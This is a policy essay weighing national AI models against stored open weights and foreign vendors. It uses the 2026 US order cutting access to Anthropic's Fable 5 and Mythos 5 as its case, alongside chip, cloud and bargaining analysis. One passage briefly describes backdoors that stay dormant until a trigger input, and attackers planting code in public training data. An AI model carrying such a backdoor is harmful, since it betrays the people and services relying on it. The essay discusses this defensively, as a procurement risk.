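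Leicht expects the premium to rise. In *The Moonshot* (2026), he accepts that fast followers would be enough if the best systems gave their owners no decisive economic or military edge, but he thinks the evidence increasingly points to such an edge. In an interview with Tom Reed, he predicts that countries with frontier AI will keep pulling further ahead once it becomes a core economic input. The workplace trials are weak evidence against him because they mostly measured AI that helps people, while his forecast concerns AI that increasingly does the work itself.

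### How much lag each use tolerates

Where an older model is good enough, a downloaded open-weight model usually is too, which is a reason not to pay for a national model for its general ability. A national programme can also do harm if it spreads from threshold uses, where a model only has to be good enough, to positional ones, where it has to keep up with competitors' models. Leicht fears that governments will protect national models through procurement rules, tax privileges and burdens on foreign products, and leave their own firms to compete with worse tools.

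The sorting below is a judgement, and it assumes that the frontier keeps advancing at about the pace of the past two years.

| Use | Kind | One-year lag | Two-year lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine letters, translation, summaries | Threshold | Tolerable | Tolerable if staff check the output |
| Medical triage | No rival, but every improvement helps | Tolerable if the model beats current practice | Doubtful, as more patients miss out on better care |
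| Software for a government's own use | Threshold | Tolerable with good automatic tests | Tolerable for small changes only |
| Long jobs that nobody checks until the end | Threshold, with compounding errors | Doubtful | Not tolerable |
| Sorting and translating intelligence | Threshold | Tolerable | Usually tolerable |
| Auditing companies that use frontier models | Partly positional | Tolerable with expert auditors | Doubtful |
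| Software for sale abroad | Positional | Possibly costly, on mixed evidence | Probably not tolerable |
| Drug discovery by companies | Positional until the patent | Costly in early research | Not tolerable in a close race |
| Detecting deception by a foreign service | Positional | Not tolerable against a well-equipped service | Not tolerable |
| Short-term trading | Positional | Not tolerable | Not tolerable |

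## Keeping services running when foreign access is cut

When a foreign model becomes unavailable, a trailing national model could take over routine tasks that an older model does well enough. The value of this fallback depends on how often foreign access fails, how long each failure lasts, and what else could take over. The best evidence on frequency and duration comes from June 2026, when a US government order took two of the world's leading models offline for 19 days.

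### The shutdown of June 2026

The two models were Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic supplied it only to vetted organisations for cyber defence (Nordqvist, 2026, *US clears limited return of Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model*). Less than two weeks before the shutdown, Anthropic announced it was extending Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy et al.).

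On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States, could access either model. The company could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that all the company's other models kept working.

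The Commerce Department acted after a US company told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards, according to press reports cited by the law firm Mayer Brown in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic replied that the technique had exposed only minor, previously known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but customers abroad lost access whether or not it was right.

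The letter's legal basis was weak. It used a procedure that lets the department tell a single company, in confidence, that it needs a licence. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule about military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to nearly all foreign nationals. The department had also concluded in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export, though Mayer Brown notes that a bill before Congress would give it explicit power over remote access. Even a good legal case is too slow to keep a service running. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, when the models had already been off for 11 days.

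The restrictions soon reached a second company. On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House wanted OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners at first. OpenAI agreed, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff in a memo quoted by Hiru News that the government was approving access "customer by customer". Winter-Levy et al. write that the government "barred" the release, but the news reports describe a request.

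On 26 June the department dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for a list of trusted organisations and their foreign employees. Nordqvist reports that more than 100 American companies and institutions were expected to regain access. Fable 5 stayed blocked. According to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), a third letter, dated 30 June, withdrew the controls on both models. Access began to return on 1 July.

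Some foreign institutions waited much longer. In late May, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. The American restrictions complicated the negotiations, and ENISA didn't get the model until September. It did not get the newer Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026).

The June 2026 shutdown did little damage. Key's *What Trump's Anthropic AI ban means for Britain* attributes this to Fable having been available for only a few days, so few services depended on it. Customers could also go back to an older Claude model. The shutdown therefore showed that a government can withdraw a model from its allies within hours, but it is weak evidence of how much damage losing all American models would do.

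Allied governments were alarmed anyway. A UK House of Commons committee warned in July that the country "may not be able to count even on its allies for access to technologies" (quoted in University of Oxford, *UK cannot rely on access to the world's most advanced AI*). *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) stresses that businesses and government users in allied countries had no contractual remedy.

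### Restrictions after July

The US government has kept some influence over who gets new models, though how much is unclear. CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) cited two unnamed people who said officials were choosing the recipients, but a White House official denied that the government approves releases. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House decided in August not to publish its framework for evaluating advanced models. Allies therefore cannot tell what would trigger another restriction.

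In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models for dangerous abilities, until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. *Locked in*, published by the British think tank IPPR in November 2026, cites the request as part of its case that Britain could lose access to critical systems. By then Washington had apparently reversed its position. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) carries a Reuters summary of a Telegraph report from 11 October saying that American developers could share models with the institute again. The request concerned early access for testers, and no British hospital or bank lost a service because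 of it.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November restricts access to chips, not models, by requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for US-headquartered buyers, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This makes a fallback model harder to run in those countries.

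### Kinds of interruption

A service can lose access to its model in several ways, including by government order, and a domestic model helps more with some of these than with others.

| Interruption | Warning and length | What a domestic model covers |
|---|---|---|
| Government order | Hours of warning; days, or indefinite | Work it does well enough, if the country can keep running it |
| Commercial withdrawal | Days to months of warning; often permanent | The same work, though other vendors usually remain |
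| Price rise | Usually some warning; lasting | Routine work only |
| Model retirement | Usually months of warning; permanent | Work already running on it, if its owner keeps old versions available |
| Outage | No warning; usually hours | Very little, unless switching is automatic |

Commercial withdrawal deserves more attention than it gets. According to a University of Surrey press release on Woodward and Rogoyski's paper, some frontier developers depend on huge investment, so a developer could fail without any government involvement. That would be fairly easy to remedy, however, because a competitor would probably want to take over its customers.

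When a developer retires a model, its replacement is usually better but behaves differently, so a court that has tested a translation system built on the old model has to test it again. Owning a model helps because the owner decides when to retire it.

### What makes a fallback work

Suppose a benefits office uses an American model to read claims and draft decisions, and suddenly loses access to it. The office has a national model, but its software contains instructions that engineers tuned by trial and error for the American one. Given the same instructions, the national model may write dates in another format or leave out a required field, causing the next program to reject the claim. Engineers can prevent this by keeping a second set of instructions for the national model and testing both models on the same old claims. If they start only after access is cut, the work could take weeks.

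The office also needs computing capacity. If public services normally send a million requests a day to foreign models and the domestic machines can handle 400,000, 600,000 go unanswered. Private companies will want the same machines on the same day. The government can keep chips idle for emergencies, which is expensive, or let researchers use them on condition that they give them up when foreign access is cut. Either way, it has to decide beforehand which services get capacity first.

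Someone must also know how to switch to the fallback. A government that used it for live work one day every few months would find out how long switching takes, how many errors appear, and whether the people who know the system still work there.

Switching time can be included in a simple estimate. Let d be the length of the cutoff in days, s the days needed to switch, and q the share of the normal benefit that the fallback restores once it is running. The share of the loss avoided is then

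q × (1 − s/d).

If foreign access is cut for 19 days and the fallback restores 75 percent of the benefit, a country that switches in four days avoids about 60 percent of the loss. A country that has never practised and needs 15 days to switch avoids about 16 percent. A fallback that takes four days to start does not reduce the loss from a one-day outage.

### What a fallback is worth

The yearly value of a fallback is the number of cutoffs per year × the days each one lasts × the loss per day × the share of the loss avoided. In a hypothetical country that expects a cutoff like June's every two years and would lose €20 million a day, this gives

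0.5 × 19 × €20 million × 0.6 = €114 million a year.

The value falls to about €30 million a year if the fallback is untested and takes 15 days to start. Testing is therefore worth more than €80 million a year in this example, far more than a few drills are likely to cost.

The other inputs are much less certain. June's order is the only one of its kind since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, which suggests one cutoff every four years and a value of €57 million. But governments have only recently begun to treat these models as a security matter, so the past four years may not be a good guide to how often cutoffs will happen.

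The daily loss depends on which models remain available. In June a ministry could go back to an older Claude model, so its loss was only the difference in value between that model and Fable. If that difference were worth €2 million a day, the fallback would be worth about €11 million a year. The €20 million figure makes sense only if the order covers every foreign model the country relies on, which has not happened yet.

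Rare but long cutoffs can matter as much as short ones. If a year-long cutoff happens once in 50 years, the fallback avoids an expected loss of 0.02 × 365 × €20 million × 0.74, or about €108 million a year. The share avoided is higher here because the four days spent switching are a small part of a year. Nobody knows whether to expect such a break with the United States once in 20 years or once in 500, so a government should distrust any precise figure for the value of its fallback.

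### Cheaper ways to get the same cover

A contract with a second foreign vendor costs little while unused and protects well against outages and commercial failures. It is less reliable against government orders, because one government can restrict several companies at once. Two weeks after the order to Anthropic, the White House was asking OpenAI to limit its next model. A second American vendor would still have worked in June, since OpenAI's existing models stayed on sale, but it would fail under a broader order. A French vendor such as Mistral would be a better second supplier for most countries, provided it had enough capacity when other customers turned to it too.

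A country that stores a copy of an open-weight model no longer depends on a vendor for access to it. A national model would require nearly everything this fallback requires, including chips, staff and tests, but the fallback saves the country the cost of training.

Therefore, only the additional loss a national model would avoid, compared with stored weights, can justify that cost. If stored weights avoided 50 percent of the loss in the hypothetical case and a national model avoided 60 percent, stored weights would be worth €95 million a year and the national model would add €19 million. The national model could also avoid less loss than stored weights, because the best downloadable model is usually stronger than the national one.

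### Objections to relying on stored weights

The case for a national model has to rest on problems with stored weights that training at home would solve. The hidden behaviour that *Against Comparative Advantage* warns about could be a backdoor, which stays inactive until a particular input triggers it. How much harm a backdoor could do depends on what the model is connected to. A stored model is a file of numbers, and it can communicate with outsiders only if the software around it provides a connection. A backdoor can do little harm in a model that drafts letters that an official reads, but it is much more dangerous in one that writes code for a tax system or acts on its own.

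Training a national model from scratch removes the foreign developer, but most of the training data still comes from the internet. Woodward and Rogoyski report that attackers already plant harmful code in public software collections, and that this code may end up in the training data of new models. Training at home therefore reduces the risk of backdoors but does not eliminate it. A country could also reduce the risk by storing a French or American open-weight model, if it accepts a somewhat weaker one.

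Political pressure is a more serious problem for countries that plan to store Chinese models. The United States has reportedly considered restricting its own users' access to them, according to the University of Surrey press release. If it asked allies to do the same, it would have influence over both their main supply and their fallback. An ally could refuse, but a ministry that expects to comply should not base its emergency plan on a Chinese model.

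If open releases stopped, stored copies would fall further behind the frontier. The newest copy is about four months behind today, so a national model that stayed one year behind would overtake it after about eight months, and one that stayed two years behind would do so after about 20. Until then, the national model would be the weaker fallback.

The possible end of open releases is probably the best argument for a national programme as a fallback, but only for one that can train from scratch, because the many projects that adapt foreign models would also be hurt. A government could also wait for signs that releases are ending before it begins training, but it might then need years to find chips and researchers. There is no American review of open releases so far, and officials told companies that they planned to review only closed models, according to GigaLaw's *White House to Exclude Review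 of Some AI Models for Security Risks*. Commercial pressure to close models is probably a greater threat to open releases than government review.

For most countries, it makes sense to prepare and test stored weights first, preferably from more than one country, and to pay for a national model only if addressing these objections still seems worth the extra cost.

### GPS and Galileo

Europe faced a similar choice over satellite navigation. The US military runs GPS, and until May 2000 it deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. The European Union spent billions of euros on its own system, Galileo, which began offering services in 2016. Ordinary phones now combine signals from both. When Galileo failed for about a week in July 2019, most people didn't notice because their phones kept using GPS. Supporters of national models can fairly cite this as a case where a second system made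 service more reliable for everyone.

However, the comparison with Galileo makes national models look better than they are. Galileo is about as accurate as GPS, and its signal is as useful for finding a street as when the service started, whereas a trailing model starts out behind and needs regular replacement. A model also needs more chips to serve more users, while a satellite can serve another million phones at no extra cost. Phones that already receive both signals also switch between them automatically.

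Europe also had no equivalent of stored model weights when it planned Galileo. The main alternative to GPS was Russia's GLONASS, which Moscow could have switched off or degraded. If Europeans could have downloaded a navigation system and run it themselves, Galileo would have been much harder to justify.

Member states also shared the cost of Galileo, so it is a better precedent for pooling money across countries, as IPPR recommends for Britain, than for building a separate model in each country.

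## Chips, cloud and law that a domestic model still depends on

A fallback model needs chips, and almost every country imports them. Many countries also hire a foreign company to run the data centre. So even if a foreign government cannot recall the model's weights, it may be able to shut down the machines that run the model or block their replacement.

If a foreign operator shuts down a cloud, the country loses installed capacity and its model stops the same day. A foreign government's ban on chip exports cuts off future supply. The chips the country already has keep running unless they depend on some remote service, so the fallback wears out over several years.

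### How many projects depend on foreign suppliers

CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, which uses data to June 2026, reports that about 63 percent of the national infrastructure and model projects in its index disclose at least one foreign partner. Four-fifths of those involve an American company, so about half of all projects have a known American partner. Woodward and Rogoyski put the share with a foreign partner at about 70 percent, but that figure comes from the index's first version, published in April. The share has since fallen because roughly half of the projects added since January disclose no foreign partner.

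Those projects may be less independent than they look, since the index does not always list suppliers as partners. It lists only Korean partners for SK Telecom's A.X K1 model, but the company trained it on up to 1,536 Nvidia chips.

CNAS also writes that the United States and China have 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI. The figure comes from Epoch AI, which estimated in May 2025 that about three-quarters of the performance of the world's large chip clusters was in the United States and 15 percent in China. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* cautions that the data covered only 10 to 20 percent of global cluster performance, although Epoch AI thought the split between countries was broadly representative. It has since retired the dataset. Its newer estimate, which counts computing power by owner instead of location, is that five American companies held 71 percent of the world's AI computing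 power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Ownership is probably the more useful measure for a government worried about shutdowns, because a data centre in Frankfurt counts towards Germany's share by location even if an American company owns it.

### What each supplier can interrupt

The speeds in this table are rough judgements.

| Layer | Who can interrupt it | How quickly | What keeps working |
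|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | The US government, through export licences; a crisis around Taiwan | Days, for new deliveries | Installed chips |
| Servers and networking | Manufacturers, mostly American and Asian, and their governments | Months, once spare parts run out | Machines that need no repair |
| Cloud operation | The operator or its home government | Minutes to hours | Only what the customer also runs elsewhere |
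| Software and updates | The vendor or its home government | At once if the software needs a remote licence check, otherwise years | Installed versions, with growing security holes |
| Energy | The domestic grid operator; fuel exporters | At once for a blackout, months for fuel | Sites with generators, for hours or days |
| Base weights and training data | The developer or its home government | At once for closed weights; open weights lose only future versions | Downloaded copies |
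| Staff | Foreign contractors and rival employers | Days for contractors, months or years for emigration | Routine work, if enough local engineers remain |
| Jurisdiction | Each supplier's home state | As fast as the supplier can act | Whatever no longer needs the supplier |

Chips are the hardest layer to replace. Nvidia supplies 45 percent of the infrastructure projects in the index, and factories in Taiwan make its best chips. US export controls long delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer, according to *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026). The European Union makes less than 10 percent of the world's semiconductors and depends almost entirely on the United States and Asia for the most advanced ones, according to Mayer Brown's *The Proposed EU Technological Sovereignty Package And European Innovation Act* (2026). France's SiPearl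 and Japan's Rapidus are working on domestic alternatives. China's Huawei already sells AI chips, but Epoch AI, in *Geopolitics of AI*, expects US controls to limit its expansion.

Servers and networking equipment come from more companies than chips do, so a country has a better chance of finding another supplier. An emergency plan still needs to cover them, because one broken network switch can idle dozens of working chips. Keeping spare parts is an easy precaution.

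A cloud's operator has the most immediate power because its administrators can lock a customer out remotely. Abu Dhabi's sovereign AI cloud has more than 4,000 Nvidia chips, and CNAS lists the American company Oracle as its operator. The chips and data are in the emirate, but if Oracle had to withdraw, the service would keep running only if local engineers could take over its operation.

Software is easy to overlook because installed programs usually keep running without their maker. But some commercial programs regularly contact a licence server and stop if they get no answer. A government can find these by disconnecting its data centre from the internet for a week and seeing what fails. Over time, the lack of security updates becomes a problem, and new models may need newer software. Meinhardt and colleagues note that moving from Nvidia to AMD or Intel would mean rewriting a lot of code,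 so a country under embargo could not simply plug in another company's chips.

Energy is mostly under domestic control, though it can be expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial electricity at about double the American price.

Of the 25 model projects that disclose their base, 14 use Llama. If Meta stopped publishing it, they would lose only future versions. Export law could also restrict access to closed weights. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, but Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the legal authority for it remains.

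A domestic model also depends on staff, who can leave. Chatham House describes a steady stream of researchers moving to the United States after Google bought the British AI company DeepMind in 2014. Emigration weakens a programme slowly, but a foreign contractor could shut it down within days if nobody else knows how to restart the system.

Each supplier's legal jurisdiction matters because one government may control several layers. If a country relies on American chips, an American cloud operator and American software, a single order from Washington could affect all three. In June, customers who rented Anthropic's models through large cloud platforms lost access along with everyone else, because the licence requirement applied to the developer.

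### Three years without new chips

Suppose a country has 10 million AI users and wants to serve them all from machines inside its borders. The figures below are illustrative assumptions, and a real planner would have to measure each one.

- Each user needs 20,000 tokens of output a day, most of it intermediate work by agents that nobody reads.
- A fully busy chip running a medium-sized open-weight model produces 1,000 tokens a second.
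- People tend to work at the same hours, so the chips average 40 percent of full load over a day.
- Six percent of the chips fail each year.

The users need 200 billion tokens a day. Each chip delivers

1,000 × 86,400 × 0.4 ≈ 34.6 million tokens a day,

so the country needs about 5,800 chips and buys 6,000. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips needs 130 to 180 megawatts, which works out at 8 to 11 megawatts for 6,000, a small load for a national grid. The 1,536 chips that trained A.X K1 would serve about 2.7 million of these users.

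The number of chips needed depends heavily on the model. A very large one such as Kimi K3 might produce a quarter as many tokens per chip, so the country would need about 23,000 chips.

An embargo now stops all deliveries. The last column of the table assumes that demand grows by 50 percent a year.

| Years of embargo | Working chips | Tokens a day | Share of constant demand served | Share of growing demand served |
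|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,000 | 207 billion | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 5,640 | 195 billion | 97% | 65% |
| 2 | 5,302 | 183 billion | 92% | 41% |
| 3 | 4,983 | 172 billion | 86% | 26% |

If demand stays constant, the country can still serve 86 percent of it after three years. Even with a chip failure rate of 10 percent a year, it could serve 76 percent. Growth in demand reduces the share it can serve much more than chip failures do. If better software got 25 percent more tokens out of each chip every year, the country could serve about half of the growing demand in year three instead of a quarter. It could also ration use, cutting off casual users to keep hospitals and tax offices running.

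Even without an embargo, the country would lose half of its capacity in an afternoon if half of its chips were in a cloud run by a foreign company and that company shut it down. Chip failures, at 6 percent a year, would take about 11 years to cause the same loss.

The country could train new models during an embargo. SK Telecom's main training run took about 73 days on at most 1,536 chips. A similar run in year three would use about 31 percent of the chips still working, so the government would have to cut services for ten weeks. The new model would probably be further behind the frontier than its predecessor was, because foreign developers would have had three more years of better chips.

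### What a sovereign cloud guarantees

"Sovereign cloud" is a marketing term for cloud services that give a customer more control over its data or operations. Meinhardt and colleagues divide the offers from Microsoft, Google and Amazon Web Services (AWS) into three types.

In the most common type, the American company still owns and runs everything but adds technical controls, such as keeping data inside the country or letting the customer hold the encryption keys. Microsoft's version makes stored data unreadable to Microsoft if the customer withdraws the key. This protects an archive well, but a model can't answer an encrypted question, so the text has to be readable somewhere while the model works on it. Confidential computing keeps that readable text within a protected part of the chip. None of these controls keeps the service running if the company has to withdraw it. Microsoft and AWS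 have promised to go to court against any order to suspend their European services, which Meinhardt and colleagues take as an admission that the companies remain exposed to US law.

In the second type, a local company runs the cloud with American technology. S3NS, majority-owned by the French defence group Thales, uses Google's technology, and Bleu, another French venture, uses Microsoft's. Both are seeking SecNumCloud, France's strictest security certificate. A foreign authority that wants data would then have to deal with a French operator under French law. The operator could also keep the service running for some time after a break with its American supplier, though without updates. Meinhardt and colleagues also place the AWS European Sovereign Cloud in this type. Only EU residents operate it, but its legal protection is narrower because AWS owns it through German subsidiaries.

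The third type is a disconnected cloud, which local staff run inside a secure site with no link to the supplier's global network. It gives the best protection against a shutdown, and governments use it mainly for defence and intelligence. Meinhardt and colleagues report doubts that all of these systems are truly isolated, so a buyer should test the isolation.

Much of the European debate concerns the US CLOUD Act of 2018. The Act allows American authorities to compel companies headquartered in the US to provide access to data, as Chatham House explains. ITPro's *EU can't afford sovereign cloud, research claims* notes that this includes data the companies store outside the United States. A legal opinion from the University of Cologne for Germany's interior ministry reached the same conclusion about data centres in the EU, according to Digital Magazin's *Cloud*. American authorities can therefore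 still demand data held on a server in Berlin if an American company controls it.

The CLOUD Act covers access to data and doesn't give anyone the power to switch a model off. To do that, Washington would need another tool, such as the export controls it used in June. A government may therefore need both encryption with its own keys, which helps against demands for stored data, and a local operator and disconnected system, which help against a shutdown.

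### European and American proposals

The European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It would sort cloud services for public bodies into four levels, according to Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement*. Level 1 requires infrastructure in the EU, level 2 independence from outside states, and level 3 European ownership, control and staff. Level 4 adds control of the whole supply chain. Digital Magazin describes level 2 as a guarantee that no state outside the EU can switch the service off remotely.

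The Commission expects about 70 percent of government data to need only level 1, 20 percent level 2, 9 percent level 3, and roughly 1 percent, including defence, level 4. For most government data, then, the Act would require a European location but would still allow an American operator, which is subject to the CLOUD Act. That may be reasonable for data that isn't sensitive, but the fallback model itself needs at least level 2 to be useful in a dispute. Europe has no advanced AI chips of its own, so a strict reading of "control" at level 4 would leave no hardware to run a large model on.

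On 11 November, Parliament's two lead negotiators presented their draft report on the proposal, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026). They fear that providers could shop around for the easiest national label, and want common standards with accredited auditors. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that they would also apply the higher levels to critical activities of private companies in sectors such as energy and health. Parliament and the member states still have to negotiate, and Jones Day's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption.

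Critics disagree about whether the Act would do too little or too much. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that it is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow. A study by the think tank ECIPE, reported by ITPro, puts the cost at €115 billion over ten years, against the Commission's upper estimate of €18 billion. A trade body whose members include Amazon and Google paid for the study, and up to €80 billion of the total depends on the rules spreading to private companies. Still, the study's finding that most of the cost comes from rewriting software is plausible. If it is right, European customers already depend so heavily on their current cloud providers that they would find it very hard to recover from a sudden shutdown.

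The US proposal that matters most for installed chips is location verification. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported advanced chips to have a way of confirming where they are, mainly to catch smuggling to China. A chip could do this by exchanging signed messages with servers at known locations. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server.

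A location check does not stop a chip from working, but under a related idea, chips would need a new digital permit every few months to keep running. Every installed chip would then depend on a remote service, and the slow decline in the example above could become a complete stop when the permits ran out. A government that buys chips as insurance should find out whether they have such a requirement built in, and whether a software update could add one.

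### Whether slower coercion is worth paying for

CNAS concludes that a national data centre built to escape American cloud platforms "only shifts exposure" to another layer of American technology. Meinhardt and colleagues find that the commercial offers often rearrange dependence without removing it, partly because the main alternatives to each American supplier are also American. Yew, Creasey and Venkatasubramanian (2025) are harsher in *'Sovereignty' Myth-Making in the AI Race*, comparing such deals to the railways and ports that European companies built in the colonies, where the host country supplied land and resources while outsiders kept control.

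The objection is right about who the suppliers are, but cutting off chips takes much longer to hurt a country than cutting off a rented model. A country that rents a foreign model can lose it within hours, while the country in the example still has most of its chips after three years. By then it may have settled the dispute or found another supplier, and Washington may have a new president. Chatham House accepts that domestic data centres bring partial gains in sovereignty even when foreign firms build them. A chip embargo also costs the supplier revenue. Sovereign AI reportedly brings in about 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue, though a ban on one small country would hardly affect that.

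How much a country gains therefore depends on what it has brought under its own control. It gains years if it owns the chips, employs the operators and can run the system without outside connections. If it trains its own model but runs it on an American company's cloud, it gains very little protection against a US government order. The years are also worth less to a country whose needs grow quickly, and even less in uses where the country must keep up with a rival, because a rival with new chips pulls ahead throughout the embargo.

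Stored open weights would last just as long on the same chips, so none of this is an argument for training a national model. Domestic training changes the row for base weights, and perhaps the one for staff. A team that has trained a model will probably know how to keep one running without a vendor's help, but engineers who run stored weights every day for live public services would learn much of that too.

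## Bargaining with foreign AI providers and governments

A government that can run its services without a foreign provider for a while can also use that time to hold out for better terms. *Against Comparative Advantage* argues that national models would improve a country's next-best alternative to American frontier AI, which would increase the country's leverage and erode American companies' pricing power. According to economists, whether an alternative improves a buyer's terms depends on if the buyer can use it during the talks or only after abandoning them.

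### Stalling and walking away

In 1950 John Nash proposed a way to predict how two rational, equally skilled bargainers will divide the gain from a deal. *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989) describes the method. Each side has a disagreement payoff, which is what it receives if there is no deal. The predicted deal maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their disagreement payoffs. If both sides care only about money, they split the joint gain equally.

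Nash's formula doesn't specify what "no deal" means in practice. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, addressed this by modelling the talks as a series of offers and counter-offers. In one version, the two sides want to settle because they lose by waiting. In the other, they fear that some outside event will end the talks. Both versions lead to Nash's solution when the pressure to settle is very small, but they call for different disagreement payoffs. In the first, the payoff is each side's income during the stalemate, such as strike pay for workers in a wage dispute. In the second, it is each side's position after the talks break down.

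An outside option is what a party receives by leaving the negotiation for good. Economists often used it as the disagreement payoff, but in the offer-and-counter-offer model it has no effect unless it is better than the deal the party would get anyway. If a buyer expects to gain 40 from a deal and could get 30 elsewhere, the seller can ignore a threat to leave, because the buyer would gain less by leaving.

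Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested this in the laboratory in *An outside option experiment* and found that the prediction did well compared with the older convention. But the result depends on the rules of the talks. If a party can leave as soon as the other side rejects its offer, it can present every offer as final, and the model then has several possible outcomes.

### What the alternative does to the price

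Suppose that a year's access to a frontier model is worth 100 to a government and costs the provider 20 to supply. The domestic model is worth d while talks are stalled, and the provider earns nothing from this customer. At a price p, the government gains 100 − p − d from a deal and the provider gains p − 20. These gains add up to 80 − d whatever the price, so their product is largest when they are equal, which gives

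p = (100 − d + 20) / 2.

With no domestic model, the price is 60. With a domestic model worth 40 during the talks, it is 40.

If the government can get that 40 only by leaving for good, the price stays at 60, because the deal already gives the government 40. An outside option worth 60 would lower the price to 40, because the provider would have to offer the government at least as much as it could get elsewhere.

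| Value of the best alternative | Price if it works during the talks | Price if it requires leaving for good |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 |
| 40 | 40 | 60 |
| 50 | 35 | 50 |
| 55 | 32.5 | 45 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 |

A tested fallback that officials can switch on for a month belongs in the middle column, and a model that would take a year of software work to adopt belongs in the last one. So a government with an untested model worth 40 could save 20 a year just by making it usable at short notice.

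If an open-weight model worth 50 is also available, a national model worth 45 has no effect in either column, because the government would use the open-weight model instead. A national model worth 55 would lower the price by 2.5 if the government can use both models during the talks, and by 5 if it must leave the talks to use either. If access to the frontier is worth €1 billion a year to the country, these savings are €25 million and €50 million a year. By comparison, Japan's support for its national model is up to 1 trillion yen, or several billion euros.

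The risk of a forced breakdown makes a domestic model more useful than the last column suggests. If an outside event has a 10 percent chance each year of ending the talks, and both sides discount the future by 10 percent a year, half of the model's value after a breakdown counts toward the government's disagreement payoff. A model worth 40 after a breakdown would then lower the price from 60 to 50, even if the government couldn't use it during an ordinary stalemate. The shutdown of June 2026 made such events easier to imagine. But stored open weights would lower the price in the same way.

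The example probably makes the buyer's position look stronger than it is, because it assumes that both sides are equally patient and that the provider's cost is only 20. If the government is twice as impatient as the provider, it gets only a third of the joint gain, and the price without an alternative is about 73. When chips are scarce, the provider could sell the same computing time to someone else, and if that is worth 50, the price without an alternative rises to 75.

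Most customers pay a list price without bargaining. Luis Garicano and Jesús Saá-Requejo argue in Silicon Continent that open-weight models limit those prices because customers can switch easily. When they wrote, the Chinese model MiniMax M2.5 cost $1.15 per million tokens of output, against $25 for Claude Opus 4.6. The limit can't be very tight if many customers pay about 20 times as much for the better model. A provider also has little reason to lower a list price that applies everywhere just because one country has its own model. Garicano and Saá-Requejo want a coalition to fund a shared open-weight model, one or two steps behind the frontier, to keep the market competitive. A reader objected under the essay that if competition already keeps models cheap, Europe should build products on top of them instead of competing to build models.

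### When the dispute is not about price

The example assumes that the seller wants revenue. Anthropic wanted to keep selling Fable 5 in June 2026, but the Commerce Department had no stake in its price. An access deal therefore needs the consent of the buyer, the developer and the US government, and the theory is much less helpful with three parties. In an example from the 1989 survey by Binmore and colleagues, three reasonably patient players must all agree, and any division of the gain can be an equilibrium.

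A domestic model may even make such a deal harder to reach. Suppose officials in Washington put the security risk of supplying the country at 50. Without a domestic model, the country and the provider jointly gain 80 from the deal, enough to compensate Washington, perhaps with concessions on trade or defence. If the country has a domestic model worth 40, their joint gain from frontier access is only 40. That is less than the 50 needed to compensate Washington, so no deal can make all three better off.

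Withholding a model achieves little if the buyer can get the same abilities elsewhere. Lawfare notes that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the day after the June order and marketed it with a promise of access without borders. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* reports that Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does but are unlikely to match Mythos 5 soon. A Chinese company's open weights therefore weakened the case for restricting Fable much more than the case for restricting Mythos. A national model a year or two behind the frontier would not have weakened either case further.

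The threat to switch also has to be credible. A provider will expect the government to give in if it knows that the domestic model is much worse or that ministries have never run it. The customer's size matters too. Brookings, a Washington think tank, expects capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle to exceed $700 billion in 2026, much of it on AI infrastructure. Providers investing on that scale can probably afford to lose one mid-sized government as a customer. A law requiring ministries to use the domestic model could make the threat more credible, but the government would then have to use the worse model if the provider still refused its terms.

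### Mutual dependence or a turn to China

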